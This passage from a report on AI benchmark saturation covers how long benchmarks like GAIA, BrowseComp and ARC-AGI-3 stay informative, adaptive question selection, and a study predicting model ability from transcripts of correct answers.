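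The main objection to curves is the expense of running the test at several budgets. The extra runs are often unnecessary for a model whose score has leveled off. On GIM, GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 in ability between its two highest reasoning settings. But Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92 between its low and high settings, nine times the gap between the best model and the top people. A cheaper option is to test each model at two budgets and run a full curve only if the score changes.

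### How long headroom lasts

The table uses 90% as a rough marker of saturation. It includes ARC-AGI-3 for comparison, with launch scores from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

| Test | Release | Best early score | First known score of 90% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | November 2023 | 15% | by June 2026 | up to 31 months |
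| SimpleQA, with search | October 2024 | not reported | March 2025 | 5 months |
| BrowseComp | April 2025 | 51.5% | April 2026 | 12 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | September 2026 | 5 months |

A low early score didn't guarantee that a benchmark would keep separating systems for long. BrowseComp was half solved at release and lasted a year, while ARC-AGI-3 started at 0.5% and lasted less than half as long. SimpleQA had little headroom almost from the start for models with search, but it still has plenty for models answering from memory, so its headroom has depended more on the conditions its builders chose than on the difficulty of the facts.

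These histories are a poor basis for predicting when a newer test will saturate, because they give very different estimates. On BrowseComp, the odds of success grew by a factor of about 1.2 each month until scores reached 90%. If the odds grew at that constant rate on DEEPWEB-BENCH, where the best model scored 33.4% in May 2026, scores would reach 90% after 16 months. GAIA's slower rate gives 20 months, and ARC-AGI-3's rate in the standard harness gives less than three. Scores on DEEPWEB-BENCH may never reach 90%, because it also awards partial credit and has an unknown ceiling.

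Evaluators may replace a test long before its scores approach 100%. The best result on Humanity's Last Exam in OpenAI's table is 65.0%, for Claude Fable 5.1 with tools. Yet Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists that exam among its legacy tests, along with GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index instead.

### What a saturated test can still yield

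Systems with similar scores may use different amounts of resources. Steel.dev lists Claude Mythos Preview at 86.9% on BrowseComp, about three points above Claude Opus 4.6, and notes that it used 4.9 times fewer tokens. A buyer might care more about the token savings than the higher score.

Evaluators can also choose questions more carefully. In *Fluid Benchmarking*, Hofmann and colleagues adapt a method from school testing:

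1. Estimate every question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of earlier models.
2. Make an initial estimate of the new model's ability.
3. Ask the question that would be most informative at that level.
4. Update the estimate and repeat until the budget runs out.

The method gives a strong model few easy questions. The researchers used results from 102 models to estimate the questions' properties, then tested the method on six other models at many points in their training. On MMLU, it gave more valid and steadier results than a random sample with fifty times as many questions.

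They also measured saturation by checking whether a model's estimated performance kept rising as its training continued. With 50 questions per benchmark, the correlation between training progress and estimated performance was 0.86 for their method and 0.62 for an existing method of choosing questions.

Adaptive selection can save a lot of money on search tests. Running Claude Opus 5 on DeepSearchQA with up to 25 turns costs $3.32 per question, or about $3,000 for all 900 questions. Fifty questions would cost $166.

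But the method can't create hard questions that a test doesn't have. Suppose a system gets 1,200 of a test's questions right 98% of the time and the other 66 right half the time, and all the questions have a discrimination of 1. The system scores 95.5%. The 66 harder questions are 5% of the test but supply 41% of its information about the system's ability. Asking only those means 95% fewer questions, but it raises the standard error of the ability estimate from 0.16 to 0.25 logits. The method also needs results from many earlier models, which are rarely available for search tests, and Hofmann and colleagues didn't test it on search agents.

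Another approach is to examine how models reach their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, tested whether transcripts of correct answers could predict performance on harder questions. The study covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each group of eight new models, they used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. They called a question "saturated" if the three best reference models all answered it correctly. The prediction methods saw only correct transcripts from saturated questions, so they couldn't use a model's mistakes. The researchers then compared each prediction with the model's measured ability on the remaining, harder questions.

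| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Assume the average ability of the reference models | 1.37 |
| Convert transcripts to lists of numbers that represent their meaning | 1.01 |
| Have a language model score each transcript | 1.01 |
| Use simple features such as length | 0.86 |
| Have a language model compare pairs of transcripts | 0.26 |

Comparing pairs cut the error by a factor of 5.3 and was the only method that did significantly better than the baseline overall. Its typical error was still about half a unit of ability, which on a question of medium difficulty is the difference between a 50% and a 62% chance of success. The method could therefore miss the difference between two closely matched models.

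The factor of 5.3 also overstates the method's advantage, because the baseline assumes that new models are no better than the average model of the previous half-year. Adding the usual improvement from one half-year to the next would probably have made a stronger baseline. But the method did have some predictive value, especially in coding, where it cut the error from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it cut it from 1.39 to 0.26. The improvements in science and mathematics were not statistically significant.

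Like search agents, coding and cybersecurity agents use tools over many steps, so the method might also work for web search. However, developers often withhold the full transcripts. Removing the models' reasoning roughly tripled the method's error in coding and nearly quadrupled it in cybersecurity. Even without the reasoning, the method beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

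The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025. In mathematics, its average squared error was 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. It underestimated the reasoning models' measured ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Removing the reasoning from their transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text explained only part of the error.

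A safety evaluator relying on these predictions would have missed a large jump in ability. Anyone who uses the method should therefore keep a few questions that current models can't solve and test every new model on them.
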